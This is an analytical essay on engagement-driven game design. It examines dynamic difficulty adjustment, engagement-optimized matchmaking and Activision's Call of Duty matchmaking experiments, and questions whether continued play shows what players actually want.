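The 1 represents the current round, and the other two terms represent the rounds expected after a win and after a loss. Xue and colleagues worked backwards from the end of the game to find the win rate at each position that gives the largest expected number of rounds.

The formula is linear in $w$, so the best win rate is always at one end of the range the game allows. Suppose a player who reaches the next level would go on to play 40 more rounds, while one who stays on this level would play 43 because they still have to clear it. If 2 per cent of players churn after a win and 5 per cent after a loss, a win is worth 39.2 future rounds and a loss 40.9, so the model recommends the hardest board available. If 15 per cent churn after a loss, the loss is worth only 36.6 rounds and the model recommends the easiest board. The model therefore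 makes winning easier only when a loss would lead to fewer future rounds than a win, and in the first case its recommendation conflicts with the wishes of any player who would rather win.

The programmers changed the difficulty through the random number that determines the board's starting arrangement. Each level had 100 possible arrangements. On one level, players won 75 per cent of rounds with the easiest arrangement and 15 per cent with the hardest, so a player who always got the hardest would need about five times as many attempts to win. The system picked at random from the five boards with win rates closest to the recommended one, to avoid repeating the same board.

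In the test, a control group received boards at random while the other group received the recommended ones. Electronic Arts increased the second group's share of players in three phases. The first two lasted about a month each, and the third had been running for about four months when Xue and colleagues reported the results.

| Phase | Share of players with adjustment | Gain in rounds played (iOS / Android) | Gain in play time (iOS / Android) |
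|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4.4% / 4.5% | 4.4% / 4.8% |
| 2 | 40% | 7.0% / 7.9% | 7.9% / 9.0% |
| 3 | 70% | 7.2% / 6.3% | 8.0% / 7.3% |

This is good evidence that the method increased play. Spending in the game did not differ significantly between the groups. Xue and colleagues say this was probably because the players the method retained were less likely to spend. They did not ask players whether they preferred the adjusted game, and did not report how often the system chose hard boards over easy ones.

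The system also ignored each player's skill, style and habits. It estimated the risk of churn from everyone who had reached the same level and attempt, so two people on their fourth try at level 50 would get the same recommendation.

### Adjusting to signs of churn

*Engagement-Oriented Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* (Mi and Gao, 2025) describes a program that monitors each player's behaviour for signs that they may quit. It divides play into intervals and records how long the person plays in each one. If that time keeps falling within a single challenge, the program treats the challenge as too hard and makes it easier. If average play time keeps falling from one challenge to the next, it treats the game as too easy and makes it harder. It ignores the start of the game and the first attempts at each challenge, when most people are motivated anyway.

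To make a role-playing game easier, the program might weaken enemies, strengthen the player's teammates and slightly raise the player's chance of landing a critical hit. It leaves the player's visible statistics alone, because changing them would reveal the adjustment.

Mi and Gao tested this with 100 people aged 19 to 29, who played games from seven genres over six weeks. Each person played every game for two days in each of three versions: one without adjustment, one that monitored play time but changed only the computer's overall skill, and one with the full system. Average play time was 181 minutes without adjustment, 215 with the intermediate version and 237 with the full system. Scores on a questionnaire about immersion, presence, flow and absorption also rose, from 16.4 to 18.8 and then 21.2.

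The questionnaire result is more interesting than the play time result, because the program itself monitors play time. It suggests that people were more absorbed as well as playing longer, although being absorbed in the adjusted game is not the same as preferring it. The reported test statistics match what one would get from comparing seven genre averages rather than 100 individuals. They show that the improvement was consistent across the games, but are little help in judging how many players it suited.

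People may play less for reasons unrelated to a game's difficulty. Mi and Gao list lack of free time and friends quitting among the reasons people stop. A player with exams next week might play a little less each evening, and the game might respond by making the monsters weaker.

### Objective and subjective difficulty

Objective difficulty is a player's probability of failing a task in the game. Subjective difficulty is how hard the task feels to the player, which researchers can learn only by asking. The controller above uses objective difficulty, on the assumption that it is a fair guide to subjective difficulty.

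In their Atari pilot study, Jarma Montoya and colleagues compared players' performance with their reported experience. Nineteen students played three old Atari games they had never tried, each at three difficulty levels. The games represented performative challenge (*Boxing*), cognitive challenge (*Word Zapper*) and decision-making (*Turmoil*, a shooting game). After each of the nine two-minute rounds, players rated their sense of mastery, immersion and challenge, among other things. Later they watched recordings of their play and described what they had been thinking. The researchers also recorded brain activity and eye movements but left those data for later analysis.

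In *Boxing*, players felt less mastery at higher difficulty and more as they gained practice. Both effects became uncertain once the analysis accounted for their scores, and Jarma Montoya and colleagues concluded that difficulty and practice affected mastery through the score. Higher scores went with more mastery, so this explanation fits the effect of practice, since scores rose by about 25 per cent from one session to the next. It is hard to reconcile with the effect of difficulty, because scores were also about 3 per cent higher with each step up in difficulty.

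In *Turmoil*, performance and perceived difficulty diverged more clearly. Players found the harder settings more challenging, but their performance, measured as points relative to deaths, did not explain why. Many ignored the score and judged difficulty by the number of enemies on the screen. Performance improved by about 16 per cent with each difficulty level, so a controller that relied on it could have kept raising the difficulty for players who already found the game hard.

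For *Word Zapper*, in which players memorise a word and then shoot its letters in order while avoiding meteorites, the study found no clear effect of difficulty on any of the three ratings. This may be because players often misunderstood or overlooked important parts of the game, as seen in the recordings. Making the meteorites rarer would not help a player who doesn't understand what they do. Jarma Montoya and colleagues recommend better tutorials for games like this, player feedback for games like *Turmoil*, and performance measures for games where these do reflect players' experience. The findings are tentative because the study used 19 students and two-minute rounds, but the *Turmoil* result is enough to show that the two sorts of difficulty can differ.

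### Hidden and announced adjustment

Most of these designs hide their adjustments from players. Hunicke and Chapman worried that visible changes would break the player's absorption in the game's world. Xue and colleagues did not make levels easier by lowering their goals, because players would have noticed on their next try and taken less pride in winning. An Electronic Arts patent application, *Realtime Dynamic Modification and Optimization of Gameplay Parameters* (Aghdaie, Kolen and colleagues, 2018), describes adjustments that users may be unable to detect. Hiding the adjustments also avoids interrupting players with a menu or an offer of help, and makes it harder for them to gain an advantage by losing on purpose.

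Research on players offers some support for this. In *Assistance in Games*, a student dissertation, Lusty (2026) considers hidden aids such as extra leniency in timing or aiming, and concludes that they can make a game more responsive without reducing players' sense of achievement, but that visible help has to be optional and suited to the situation.

But that sense of achievement may depend on players not knowing about the adjustment. Denisova and Cairns (2015), in *Adaptation in Digital Games*, suggest that adjustment may give players a "watered down" experience instead of a true challenge. *Dynamic difficulty adjustment in single-player games*, a thesis from Aalto University, tested how players react when they learn of the adjustment after playing. Of the achiever-type players, those who care most about accomplishing goals, 22.6 per cent felt that it diminished their achievement. Gomme's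 basketball player feels the same disappointment on discovering that the hoop moves, though most achievers in the thesis did not report it.

In the same thesis, players who knew about the adjustment beforehand rated the game 15 per cent more challenging than players who did not. Believing that a game adapts can change how it feels, so the informed players may not have faced harder opposition. The thesis recommends mentioning the adjustment in a game's marketing, so that people who dislike it can buy something else.

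Lusty's conclusion and the thesis's findings are compatible. Hidden help may leave players' pride intact while it stays hidden, but a minority feel cheated when they discover it. The discovery may matter less to a striving player than to an achievement player, since the striving player still struggled against the easier level.

Hiding the adjustment is also a problem for the player seeking mastery in the controller example. If the difficulty falls from 0.60 to 0.45 without notice, they may believe they have learned the level when it has become easier. They cannot object to the change, or reverse it with a manual setting, unless they know it happened.

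Competition between people makes the problem more visible, since helping one player puts another at a disadvantage. Gonçalves, Barros and colleagues (2024), in *The Trick is to Stay Behind?*, used questionnaires and group interviews to study ways of balancing players of different ability. Participants' responses suggested that victories should still reflect individual merit and that players should have a say in the balancing before and during the game. Participants also favoured balancing that is built into the game, as when everyone knows that the player in last place gets the best items.

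## Matchmaking that maximises engagement

When people play each other online, much of the difficulty comes from the opponent. Games usually choose opponents through skill-based matchmaking, which groups players of similar estimated skill. The estimates come from rating systems such as Elo, best known from chess. A player's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, and it changes most when the result is surprising.

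Operators have generally assumed that players enjoy the close matches that skill-based matchmaking produces. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017) challenged that assumption with Engagement Optimized Matchmaking, a method developed partly at Electronic Arts. It aims to keep as many people playing as possible.

### Pairing players by their risk of leaving

The method is for games between two players. Chen and colleagues treat everyone waiting for a match as a node in a network and draw a line, or edge, between every two of them. The weight of an edge is the sum of two churn risks: the chance that the first player stops playing after facing the second, and the chance that the second stops after facing the first. The program then pairs everybody off in the way that gives the lowest total:

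$$\min_{M} \sum_{(i,j)\in M} \left(c_{ij} + c_{ji}\right)$$

Here $M$ is a complete set of pairs and $c_{ij}$ is player $i$'s churn risk after a match with player $j$. There are more than 650 million ways to pair off 20 players, but efficient methods for finding the best pairing have existed since the 1960s.

To estimate the risks, Chen and colleagues assume that an opponent affects a player's churn only through the result, so an opponent who wins by tedious tactics counts the same as one who wins brilliantly. The program therefore needs a rating system to predict who will win, and a second model to predict how likely each player is to leave after a win, a loss or a draw.

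The risk of leaving depends heavily on a player's recent results. These are the figures for one of Electronic Arts' games, with churn defined as not playing for seven days:

| Last three results, most recent last | Churn risk |
|---|---|
| Draw, loss, win; loss, loss, win; loss, draw, win; or three draws | 2.6–2.7% |
| Three wins | 3.7% |
| Draw, loss, loss; loss, win, loss; or loss, draw, loss | 4.6–4.7% |
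| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Three losses | 5.1% |

Players were more likely to leave after three straight wins than after a win that followed two losses. *Match experiences affect interest*, a study of 42 days of server logs from a competitive game, likewise found that consecutive wins can increase churn. It also found that weaker opponents reduced churn more than fair matches did.

### A pool of four players

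Suppose four players are waiting. A and C are strong, while B and D are weak. A has lost twice in a row, and the other three have each won twice. Ignoring draws, suppose that equally skilled players each win half the time and that a strong player beats a weak one 80 per cent of the time. The churn table then gives these risks, using 2.6 per cent for a win after two losses:

| Player | Churn risk after a win | Churn risk after a loss | Expected risk with A–C and B–D | Expected risk with A–B and C–D |
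|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (strong, two losses) | 2.6 | 5.1 | 3.85 | 3.10 |
| B (weak, two wins) | 3.7 | 4.9 | 4.30 | 4.66 |
| C (strong, two wins) | 3.7 | 4.9 | 4.30 | 3.94 |
| D (weak, two wins) | 3.7 | 4.9 | 4.30 | 4.66 |
| Total | | | 16.75 | 16.36 |

Skill-based matchmaking would choose A–C and B–D. Engagement Optimized Matchmaking chooses A–B and C–D, which lowers total churn risk by 0.39 points. A win reduces A's churn risk by 2.5 points but B's by only 1.2, so moving some of B's chance of winning to A lowers their combined risk. The match between C and D contributes nothing to this reduction, because they have the same record and any gain for C is an equal loss for D. D gets a much stronger opponent only because B is no longer available.

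B's chance of losing rises from 50 to 80 per cent. This conflicts with B's preferences if B wanted an even match, but not if B hoped to play someone stronger as a test. A may be dissatisfied too. Chen and colleagues mention risk-takers who enjoy difficult matches, and if A is one of them, A would rather have met C.

If B had lost twice and A had won twice, the same calculation would favour equal-skill pairing, by 16.75 points to 17.14, because nobody in this pool is weak enough to give B an easy win. Matchmaking can help a strong player on a losing streak by assigning a weaker opponent, who will probably lose, but it can't do this for the weakest players because they have no weaker opponents.

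### When equal-skill pairing is best and worst

Chen and colleagues also worked out when skill-based matchmaking would maximise engagement. Suppose that churn depends only on the result of the latest match, and write $c(W)$, $c(L)$ and $c(D)$ for the risk after a win, a loss and a draw. Equal-skill pairing is best if

$$c(W) + c(L) > 2\,c(D)$$

because two players who draw are then less likely to leave than a winner and a loser, and equal-skill pairing aims for as many draws as possible. If the inequality is reversed, equal-skill pairing is the worst method of all. If churn depends only on a player's state before the match, the choice of opponent makes no difference, and random pairing does as well as any other.

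This argument requires close matches to produce more draws. But in the game that Chen and colleagues studied, about 20 per cent of matches were drawn whatever the gap in skill. If churn in that game depended only on the latest result, each match would add the same expected churn no matter who played, so neither condition would favour or rule out equal-skill pairing. Any advantage for the new method had to come from differences in players' recent histories, as it does in the example with four players.

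### The simulation

Chen and colleagues used data on 36.9 million matches between 1.68 million players in the first half of 2016 to estimate players' ratings and to train a model that predicted whether someone would play again within eight hours. In each round of the simulation, the program filled a pool with players drawn from the data, paired them, and chose the match results and departures at random according to the predicted probabilities. It then counted the players who stayed. The figures below are averages over 10,000 rounds, and the last column is calculated from them.

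| Players in pool | Stayed, equal-skill | Stayed, random | Stayed, Engagement Optimized | Gain over equal-skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.52 | 51.81 | 51.90 | −1.2% |
| 200 | 103.96 | 103.97 | 104.24 | 0.3% |
| 300 | 156.05 | 156.09 | 157.50 | 0.9% |
| 400 | 207.43 | 207.09 | 209.37 | 0.9% |
| 500 | 259.24 | 259.65 | 261.19 | 0.8% |

Chen and colleagues report that their method beat skill-based matchmaking by 1.1 and 0.6 per cent in the two largest pools, but those figures match its lead over random pairing. The mistake hardly affects their average gain of 0.7 per cent over skill-based matchmaking. However, that average leaves out the pool of 100 players, where skill-based matchmaking did better. With all five pools included, the average gain is about 0.3 per cent.

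The result for 100 players is puzzling. The simulation used the same models to choose the pairs and to decide who left, so the method should have come out ahead on average in every pool. Chen and colleagues suggest that a small pool makes randomness matter more and leaves less room to arrange opponents. Less room could shrink the method's lead but not reverse it. Chance is also unlikely to explain the result. If players left independently of one another, chance would typically produce a gap of less than 0.1 players over 10,000 rounds, but the actual gap was 0.62.

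Chen and colleagues also say the method would retain 15 per cent more players over 20 matches. They extrapolated this figure by raising 1.007 to the twentieth power. The simulation drew new players for every round, so someone like B, whose loss kept A in the game, never returned to the pool with that loss on their record.

Another difficulty is that the churn model learned from observational data, so a link between losing and leaving may not be causal. A tired player may play badly, lose and go to bed, and an easier opponent would not have kept them up. With an eight-hour limit, going to bed can count as churn, which may partly explain why nearly half the simulated players left in each round.

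The length of that limit can also change which matches look best. In *How to Properly Use AI to Optimize Game Matchmaking Systems?*, a matchmaking developer reports that certain patterns of wins and losses improved same-day retention, but that a sudden win after a losing streak often reduced it, the opposite of what the Electronic Arts table suggests. The developer warns that a system that simply followed such data might prolong losing streaks, because frustrated people play on for a while before they quit, which is known as "rage retention".

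### Planning a series of matches

Engagement Optimized Matchmaking considers one match at a time. In *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*, a separate team (Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei, 2026) worked out how to plan a whole series of matches, accounting for how each match changes the player pool for later ones.

Their simplest model has strong players and weak players. A strong player always beats a weak one, equals each win half the time, and anyone who loses twice running leaves for good. Let $v_W$ be the number of further rounds in which a player can expect to remain active after a win, and $v_L$ the number after a loss. Under skill-based matchmaking,

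$$v_W = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}v_W + \tfrac{1}{2}v_L, \qquad v_L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + v_W)$$

which gives $v_W = 5$ and $v_L = 3$.

Suppose the operator departs from skill-based matchmaking for one round and pairs a strong player who has just lost with a weak player who has just won. The strong player is certain to win and can expect $1 + 5 = 6$ more rounds instead of 3. The weak player is certain to lose and can expect $1 + 3 = 4$ instead of 5. Together they can expect ten rounds instead of eight, even though the weak player can expect fewer.

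According to Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei's 2022 abstract, the best policy in this model arranges as many of these matches as possible. If there are too many weak players, it may also pair strong players with weak ones who have just lost. In the simplest model, the weak player is then certain to leave, but the policy can still maximise total engagement because it also accounts for how the mix of skills affects later matches. The objective counts how many people are playing, regardless of who they are.

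For a more realistic test, the three researchers fitted a model with more skill levels and gradual churn risks to data from the chess website Lichess. INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, reports that the data covered 5.4 million matches. The best policy increased engagement, measured as the total number of active players summed over all periods, by 4 to 6 per cent over skill-based matchmaking. The press release also mentions gains of up to 50 per cent, but only under certain theoretical conditions.

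The gain does not depend much on the initial mix of skill. It ranged from 3.2 to 6.9 per cent when Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei tried three other mixes. Random pairing did worse than skill-based matchmaking every time, whereas in the Electronic Arts simulation the two were usually about equal. The total benefit in the Lichess model is always finite, so it is doubtful that a small advantage compounds indefinitely, as the 15 per cent figure might suggest.

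These gains are also only calculated, since nobody on Lichess played the recommended matches. The model treats each player's skill as fixed and every departure as permanent, so it cannot represent someone who improves by facing stronger opponents or who returns after a month off. It also doesn't account for players noticing that their opponents depend on their recent results, which might change how they feel about winning and losing.

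### Matchmaking tested on live players

Some related systems have gone beyond simulation. In *EnMatch* (2024), Wang, Liu and colleagues at the Chinese company NetEase extended engagement-based matchmaking to team games and deployed it in two of them. They first compared teams of three equally ranked players with teams of one high-ranked and two low-ranked players in a three-against-three game, using 10,000 winning and 10,000 losing teams of each kind.

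Among winning teams, the mixed ones exchanged 19 per cent more chat messages and 16 per cent more upvotes, and gave 12 per cent fewer downvotes. Losing mixed teams also chatted and upvoted more than other losing teams, but gave 3 per cent more downvotes. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that equal ranks are not enough for a good experience. The upvotes are better evidence for this than the chat messages, since teammates also use chat to complain.

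They also found that a player's role matters. After three straight losses, 8.4 per cent of players in leading roles left, compared with 6.2 per cent of those in supporting roles. After three straight wins, 5.9 per cent of supporting players left, compared with 4.9 per cent of leading players.

Engagement and fairness can also improve together. *CUPID* (2024) describes a system that adds a second stage of matchmaking to a mobile team battle game to make matches fairer and give players positions they like. In a live experiment, it produced more balanced matches than one-stage matchmaking and improved several measures of engagement, including how often players cancelled while waiting for a match. An operator can therefore pursue engagement without giving up close matches, but that objective gives it no reason to keep them where uneven matches retain more players.

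### Computer-controlled opponents in *PUBG*

When two people play each other, one of them has to lose. If a player faces a program instead, they can win without another person getting a worse match. In 2020, *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, a shooting game in which dozens of players fight to be the last alive, began adding computer-controlled opponents to some matches. The developers wanted to help less skilled players, who were often eliminated early and gave up.

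*Interlopers or Catalysts?*, a study by Zhechao Yang, Qili Wang and Liangfei Qiu, followed 3,798 players of the PC version from December 2019 to August 2020. The researchers measured how much people's play changed after their first match against AI opponents and compared this with the change among people who faced only humans. According to George Mason University's *Fake it until they make it*, those who faced AI opponents played 16.7 per cent more games and spent 49.3 per cent more time in the game each week. The effect was strongest among novices, but skilled players also played more.

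The size of this effect is much less certain than its direction. Nobody assigned players to AI opponents at random, and people who play often have more chances to meet one. Yang, Wang and Qiu checked for this and found that earlier play did not consistently predict who would meet an AI opponent or when, and they got similar results after matching players with comparable histories. However, a player has to play to meet an AI opponent, so the first week after the change always includes at least one match. That may help explain why the estimated rise in the share of matches played with friends was 0.34 in that week and only about 0.08 to 0.11 in each of the next eight.

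The study period also included the first COVID-19 lockdowns. In the main analysis, the researchers adjusted for anything that affected all players in a given week. When they adjusted instead for the number of confirmed US cases, the estimate for play time fell from 0.493 to 0.284 on a logarithmic scale.

That scale makes the percentages hard to interpret, because in many weeks people did not play at all. Another method gave a 78 per cent increase in games. In absolute terms, the average gain was about two and a half minutes and a quarter of a game per week, so the percentages are large partly because the average person in the sample played so little.

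Players knew that some opponents might be programs. But University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends* explains that they could not tell which ones during a match, and that people who wanted only human opponents could choose other modes. Players could identify the programs afterwards from the match records. This is more open than most hidden difficulty adjustment.

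That uncertainty may be part of why the design works. Yang, Wang and Qiu argue that players took their wins as signs of their ability, which gave them the confidence to continue. Yang told George Mason University that the achievement might feel less valuable if the opponents were obviously artificial. So this design may conflict with what a player wants if they want an accurate measure of their progress, even if they enjoy the wins.

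Other players seem to want what it provides. Yang, Wang and Qiu interviewed ten people who had played at least ten matches of each kind. One used matches with AI opponents to recover confidence after a bad run, and another preferred them when playing with friends because there was less pressure. The interviewees had kept playing, however, and the study included no one who had quit because of the AI opponents.

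### A patent on matchmaking and purchases

Chen and colleagues noted that an operator could replace retention in their method with another objective, such as spending. The publisher Activision had already applied for a patent on using matchmaking to sell in-game items. *System and method for driving microtransactions in multiplayer video games* (Marr, Kaplan and Lewis, 2017) describes a program that looks for an item a player might want but does not own, then matches the player with somebody who has it. The owner may be a more skilled player whom the first would like to imitate, such as an expert sniper with a particular rifle. The program records whether the first player later buys the item.

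If the player makes the purchase, the program can choose a next match in which the item is especially useful, "giving the player an impression that the particular weapon was a good purchase". Either match could conflict with the player's preferences. A novice who wanted an even contest may be matched with an expert because the expert's equipment is for sale. After the purchase, the novice may enjoy the next match but learn little about how good the weapon usually is. If they then buy another, that purchase is poor evidence of what they would have chosen after a more typical match.

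The program described in the patent can also give weight to waiting time, connection speed and a player's request to be with friends, and it can look for easier opponents or better teammates for someone who is doing badly. It judges whether a match was enjoyable using proxies such as session length and signs of frustration. The same system could thus serve a player's stated preferences or the operator's sales, depending on how much weight the operator gives each.

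There is no evidence that Activision used the sales method. The US patent office granted the patent in October 2017. *Activision Patent Encourages Microtransaction Spending Through Matchmaking* (Gwaltney, 2017) reports the company's statement that a research team working independently of its studios had filed the patent in 2015, and that it "has not been implemented in-game". The studio Bungie also denied that the method was in *Destiny*, which Activision published. Activision has since tested on live players how much weight matchmaking should give to skill, but those experiments don't show whether it arranges matches to sell equipment.

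## Whether continued play shows what players want

Activision ran its live tests in *Call of Duty*, its series of online shooting games, and judged them largely by whether people finished their matches and came back. Many operators treat continued play as a sign that players like what they are getting. That inference needs three premises:

1. Players are free to leave.
2. They know what the alternatives are.
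3. Staying reflects their considered wishes, and not just an urge to play one more match.

Without the third premise, continued play may still be evidence of revealed preference, but it is weak evidence of what players would endorse on reflection.

### Activision's experiments

Activision's *The Role of Skill in Matchmaking* (2024) explains that the series gives most weight to connection quality, then to waiting time, and less to several other factors, including skill. In early 2024 the company loosened the limits on skill differences within a match for half of the North American players of *Modern Warfare III*, though skill still counted for something. The other half kept the usual settings as a control group. After a month, Activision divided the players with looser matching into ten equal groups by skill and compared them with the control group.

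The share of players who returned within 14 days fell in nine of the ten groups and rose only in the most skilled. Mid-match quitting increased significantly across 80 per cent of players and fell meaningfully only among the top tenth. Lopsided matches, which Activision defines in the mode Team Deathmatch as those won by more than 30 points, became more common for everybody. The weakest 20 to 30 per cent of players made fewer kills per minute, the top tenth made more, and the rest saw no significant change.

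Several news outlets misread these figures. The 80 per cent is the share of players who belonged to groups that quit more often, but GamesIndustry.biz's *Over 90% of Call of Duty players play less without skills-based matchmaking* reported that the quit rate "rose by 80%". TechRadar's *Modern Warfare 3 players are less likely to play the game* said the number of players who quit rose "to 80%". TweakTown's *Activision ran a secret experiment with 50% of Call of Duty's players* similarly reported lower return rates among 90 per cent of players as a 90 per cent fall in returns. Kerr (2024) reported both figures correctly in *Deprioritizing skill-based matchmaking turned Call of Duty into The Bad Place*. Activision conceded that the actual fall in returns "may appear small".

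Activision expects the small effect to compound. If the weakest players leave, those just above them become the weakest and start to lose more, so they leave too, until only the best remain. This is plausible, but a one-month test can show only the first step.

The experiment is still much better evidence than the churn figures behind Engagement Optimized Matchmaking, which came from ordinary play. Activision decided which players got looser matching, so a tired player who lost and went to bed was about equally likely to be in either half. Friends from different halves could play together, which made the comparison slightly less clean.

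Activision also ran the reverse test and tightened skill matching in the same game. Quitting fell for 90 per cent of players, and weaker players made more kills and scored more points per minute. The most skilled players did worse, and Activision did not adopt the change, saying that it wanted a balance. This decision is hard to reconcile with the idea that players who keep playing are getting what they want. If finishing a match shows that a player likes the matchmaking, then nine players in ten wanted tighter matching than Activision gave them. The company may have thought that the harm to the best players mattered more, but in that case it did not base its decision on quit rates alone.

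Every match has a fixed set of placings, so matchmaking cannot raise one player's placing without lowering another's. Activision says that using skill in matchmaking improves the final placing of 80 to 90 per cent of players, which means the rest must finish lower. Players in the weakest tenth finished in the bottom half of a Team Deathmatch nearly 90 per cent of the time in a *Call of Duty* game with little skill matching, and about 75 per cent of the time in one with tighter matching.

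### Free to leave

Playing *Call of Duty* is voluntary, but a player who dislikes the matchmaking can avoid it only by giving up the whole game, including the maps they know, the equipment they have earned and perhaps the friends they play with. Continuing to play shows at most that they prefer the game as a whole, including its matchmaking, to whatever else they might do that evening.

The experiment avoids part of this problem because both groups had the same game apart from the matchmaking. But the matchmaking change affects return rates only if it makes players leave or stay. Someone who hated the looser matches but loved everything else would have returned anyway, and would have looked the same in the data as someone who was content.

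Players can leave a game more easily when a similar one is available. PC Gamer's *Activision secretly experimented on 50% of Call of Duty players* pointed out that *XDefiant*, a free rival, had no skill-based matchmaking. In 2025, GamesRadar+'s *Activision finally gives in* linked Activision's retreat from skill-based matchmaking to pressure from another competitor, *Battlefield 6*. If that is right, the prospect of players leaving helped bring about a change that years of complaints had not. It would also mean that many players had stayed earlier because they lacked a good alternative.

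### Knowing the alternatives

VGC's *Removing skill-based matchmaking leads to a drop in players, Activision study suggests* (2024) reported that Activision did not tell players about the 2024 experiment. Players therefore could not quit in protest at the change, so the results reflect the matches themselves rather than opinions about matchmaking. However, nobody in the test chose between the two systems.

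According to PC Gamer, the critics find it tiring to play at full effort in every match of a game that most people play casually. They would accept being crushed now and then in return for some easy matches. Players who were crushed during the test had no way of knowing that the match was part of a more varied mix, so they could not decide whether the variety was worth the heavy losses.

Players got a better chance to compare skill-based and open matchmaking in October 2025, when the studio Treyarch held a public trial of *Black Ops 7* that included a separate set of game modes with open matchmaking. Treyarch announced afterwards that "minimal skill consideration" would be the default in the finished game, according to PC Gamer's *After warring with fans for years*. In Windows Central's *Call of Duty* (2025), the writer, who had felt protected by skill-based matchmaking, describes coming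 to love open matchmaking after some initial trouble.

When the game launched in November, players could see which matchmaking system they were choosing. Pure Xbox's *Call Of Duty Dev Clarifies Skill-Based Matchmaking Options In Black Ops 7* (2025) describes playlists labelled Open, where skill counted for little, and Standard, where it was an important factor. This came closer to meeting the second premise than anything before it. But most playlists were Open and only one was Standard, so someone who wanted a particular mode might have had to accept Open matchmaking to get it.

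A year earlier, Activision had predicted on its Call of Duty website that weaker and average players would avoid a playlist that ignored skill, leaving the best players to face one another. *Black Ops 7* did not test this prediction, because its open matchmaking was the default and still gave skill some weight.

Players also had to trust that the labels were accurate. XclusiveAce, a YouTuber who runs his own tests of the games, concluded that open matchmaking at launch was not the system from the beta. Treyarch replied that "nothing has changed", as Dot Esports reported. Outsiders can see who is in a match but not the rules that put them there, so neither statement settles whether the system changed.

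In July 2026 the company replaced the matchmaking in some *Black Ops 7* playlists with a system it said was inspired by older games in the series. Mahmoud, in *Call of Duty is further reducing skill-based matchmaking*, took this to mean even less emphasis on skill. In a later explanation, quoted in *Call of Duty offers 'clarity' on new matchmaking system*, the company promised "smarter team balancing", varied matches, fewer half-empty matches and a better experience for groups of mixed ability. It did not specify how much weight the new system gave to skill.

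The argument intensified in August, when the company said it would use the July system in the beta of its next game, *Modern Warfare 4*. GamesRadar+'s *Modern Warfare 4 beta hasn't even started yet* reports the figures the company published in its defence. Since the change, quit rates had fallen in every skill group, by 41 per cent for more than half of players, and searches for a match were shorter than in the previous season. Under open matchmaking, the company had seen quit rates more than 32 per cent higher and kills over 14 per cent lower. It also cited a figure of over 50 per cent for "Not Fun" ratings, but GamesRadar+'s wording leaves unclear whether most ratings were negative or negative ratings had risen by half.

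Players disputed some of this. Reader notes on the company's posts said that searches had become longer, and cited a test by XclusiveAce. The quitting figures compare one season with the next, and the July season brought new content along with the new matchmaking, so the content might account for some of the improvement. The figures also fit poorly with the idea that the July system put less emphasis on skill, because tighter matching reduced quitting in 2024. The better team balancing may have made the difference, or the new system may not have been looser.

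*Modern Warfare 4* came out in October 2026 without the labels. On the first day, Highton (2026) reported in *Modern Warfare 4 Multiplayer Doesn't Have Open Matchmaking Playlist* that every playlist took account of skill in the usual way. He corrected himself a day later in *Does Modern Warfare 4 Have SBMM or Open Matchmaking?*, reporting that XclusiveAce and other players had found that a group of playlists called Popular Modes mixed players of more varied ability and kept them together from one match to the next. Highton had also stayed with the same players there, and wrote that the developers were choosing to stay quiet about it.

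Keeping players together is only indirect evidence, because a studio could do it with any rule about skill, as the Open playlists in *Black Ops 7* did with theirs. On 24 October, *Modern Warfare Director Says 'Perfect' Matchmaking A Pipe Dream* (Kotzer, 2026) still described the game as seemingly all skill-based. It quotes the multiplayer director, Joe Cecot, who said the team could measure when a system harmed a large percentage of players but was not discussing "exact specifics on matchmaking". If the players' findings are correct, many people are now using open matchmaking without having chosen it, so the popularity of those playlists is no evidence that they prefer it.

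### Impulse and considered preference

Even a well-informed player who could easily leave might stay for reasons they would not endorse. In a model by Kleinberg and colleagues, each person has two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to whatever has just happened, while System 2 looks ahead and weighs an activity against other uses of the time. The model concerns social media feeds, but it works equally well with matches in place of posts.

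After each match, there is a probability $q$ that system 2 still wants to play on. Once it has had enough, further matches are worth nothing to it. However, there is a probability $p$ each time that system 1 starts another match before system 2 can stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the "moreishness" of the content, as with snacks that are hard to put down. Let $v$ be the average value of a match that system 2 wants, and $W$ the value of spending the same time on something else. The expected number of matches in a session, $T$, and the expected net benefit to system 2, $S$, are then

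$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If $S$ would be negative, the person does not start a session at all. The table gives the results for four versions of a game, with $v = 1.5$ and $W = 1$:

| Version | $q$ | $p$ | Matches per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3/4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Harder to stop playing | 3/4 | 1/2 | 5 | 1 |
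| Harder still to stop playing | 3/4 | 2/3 | 6 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 5/6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

The last two versions both produce sessions of six matches, so an operator who only counts matches cannot tell them apart, even though the player gains nothing from one and more than ever from the other. If the operator makes the third version any more moreish, the player quits completely ("cold turkey"). The operator would see play increase steadily and then stop without warning.

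A feature that makes a match harder to walk away from can also make it better, so a more moreish game is not always worse for the player. A tense finish might do both. Suppose that $v = 1.5 + p$ and $q$ stays at 3/4. The player is then best off when $p$ is 0.5, with sessions of five matches and a net benefit of 3. An operator that wanted as much play as possible would raise $p$ to about 0.84, where sessions would last more than nine matches and the net benefit would be back to zero.

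The model also supports a weaker version of the inference. In the model, System 2 decides whether to start a session, so a person who knows their own habits and keeps coming back must expect to lose nothing by playing. They might still prefer a version that was easier to stop. Activision's return rate is therefore somewhat better evidence of what players want than total hours played, since returning on another day requires a new decision. In practice, people also open games out of habit.

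Activision surveys players and reports a strong negative correlation between quitting and self-reported fun, which supports its use of quit rates as a proxy for enjoyment. But a player can have fun in every match of an evening and still wish they had gone to bed after the second. In such cases, Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2 preferences as the person's real preferences. Someone who thinks a late night with friends was worth the lost sleep might disagree.

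### Teaching the system

Users who understand that an algorithm learns from their behaviour can try to teach it what they want. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) worked out how far ahead they would need to plan. In Shirali's model, the user's system 2 decides whether to accept what the algorithm offers, and system 1 then decides how long to stay with it. The algorithm's objective is to maximise total time spent.

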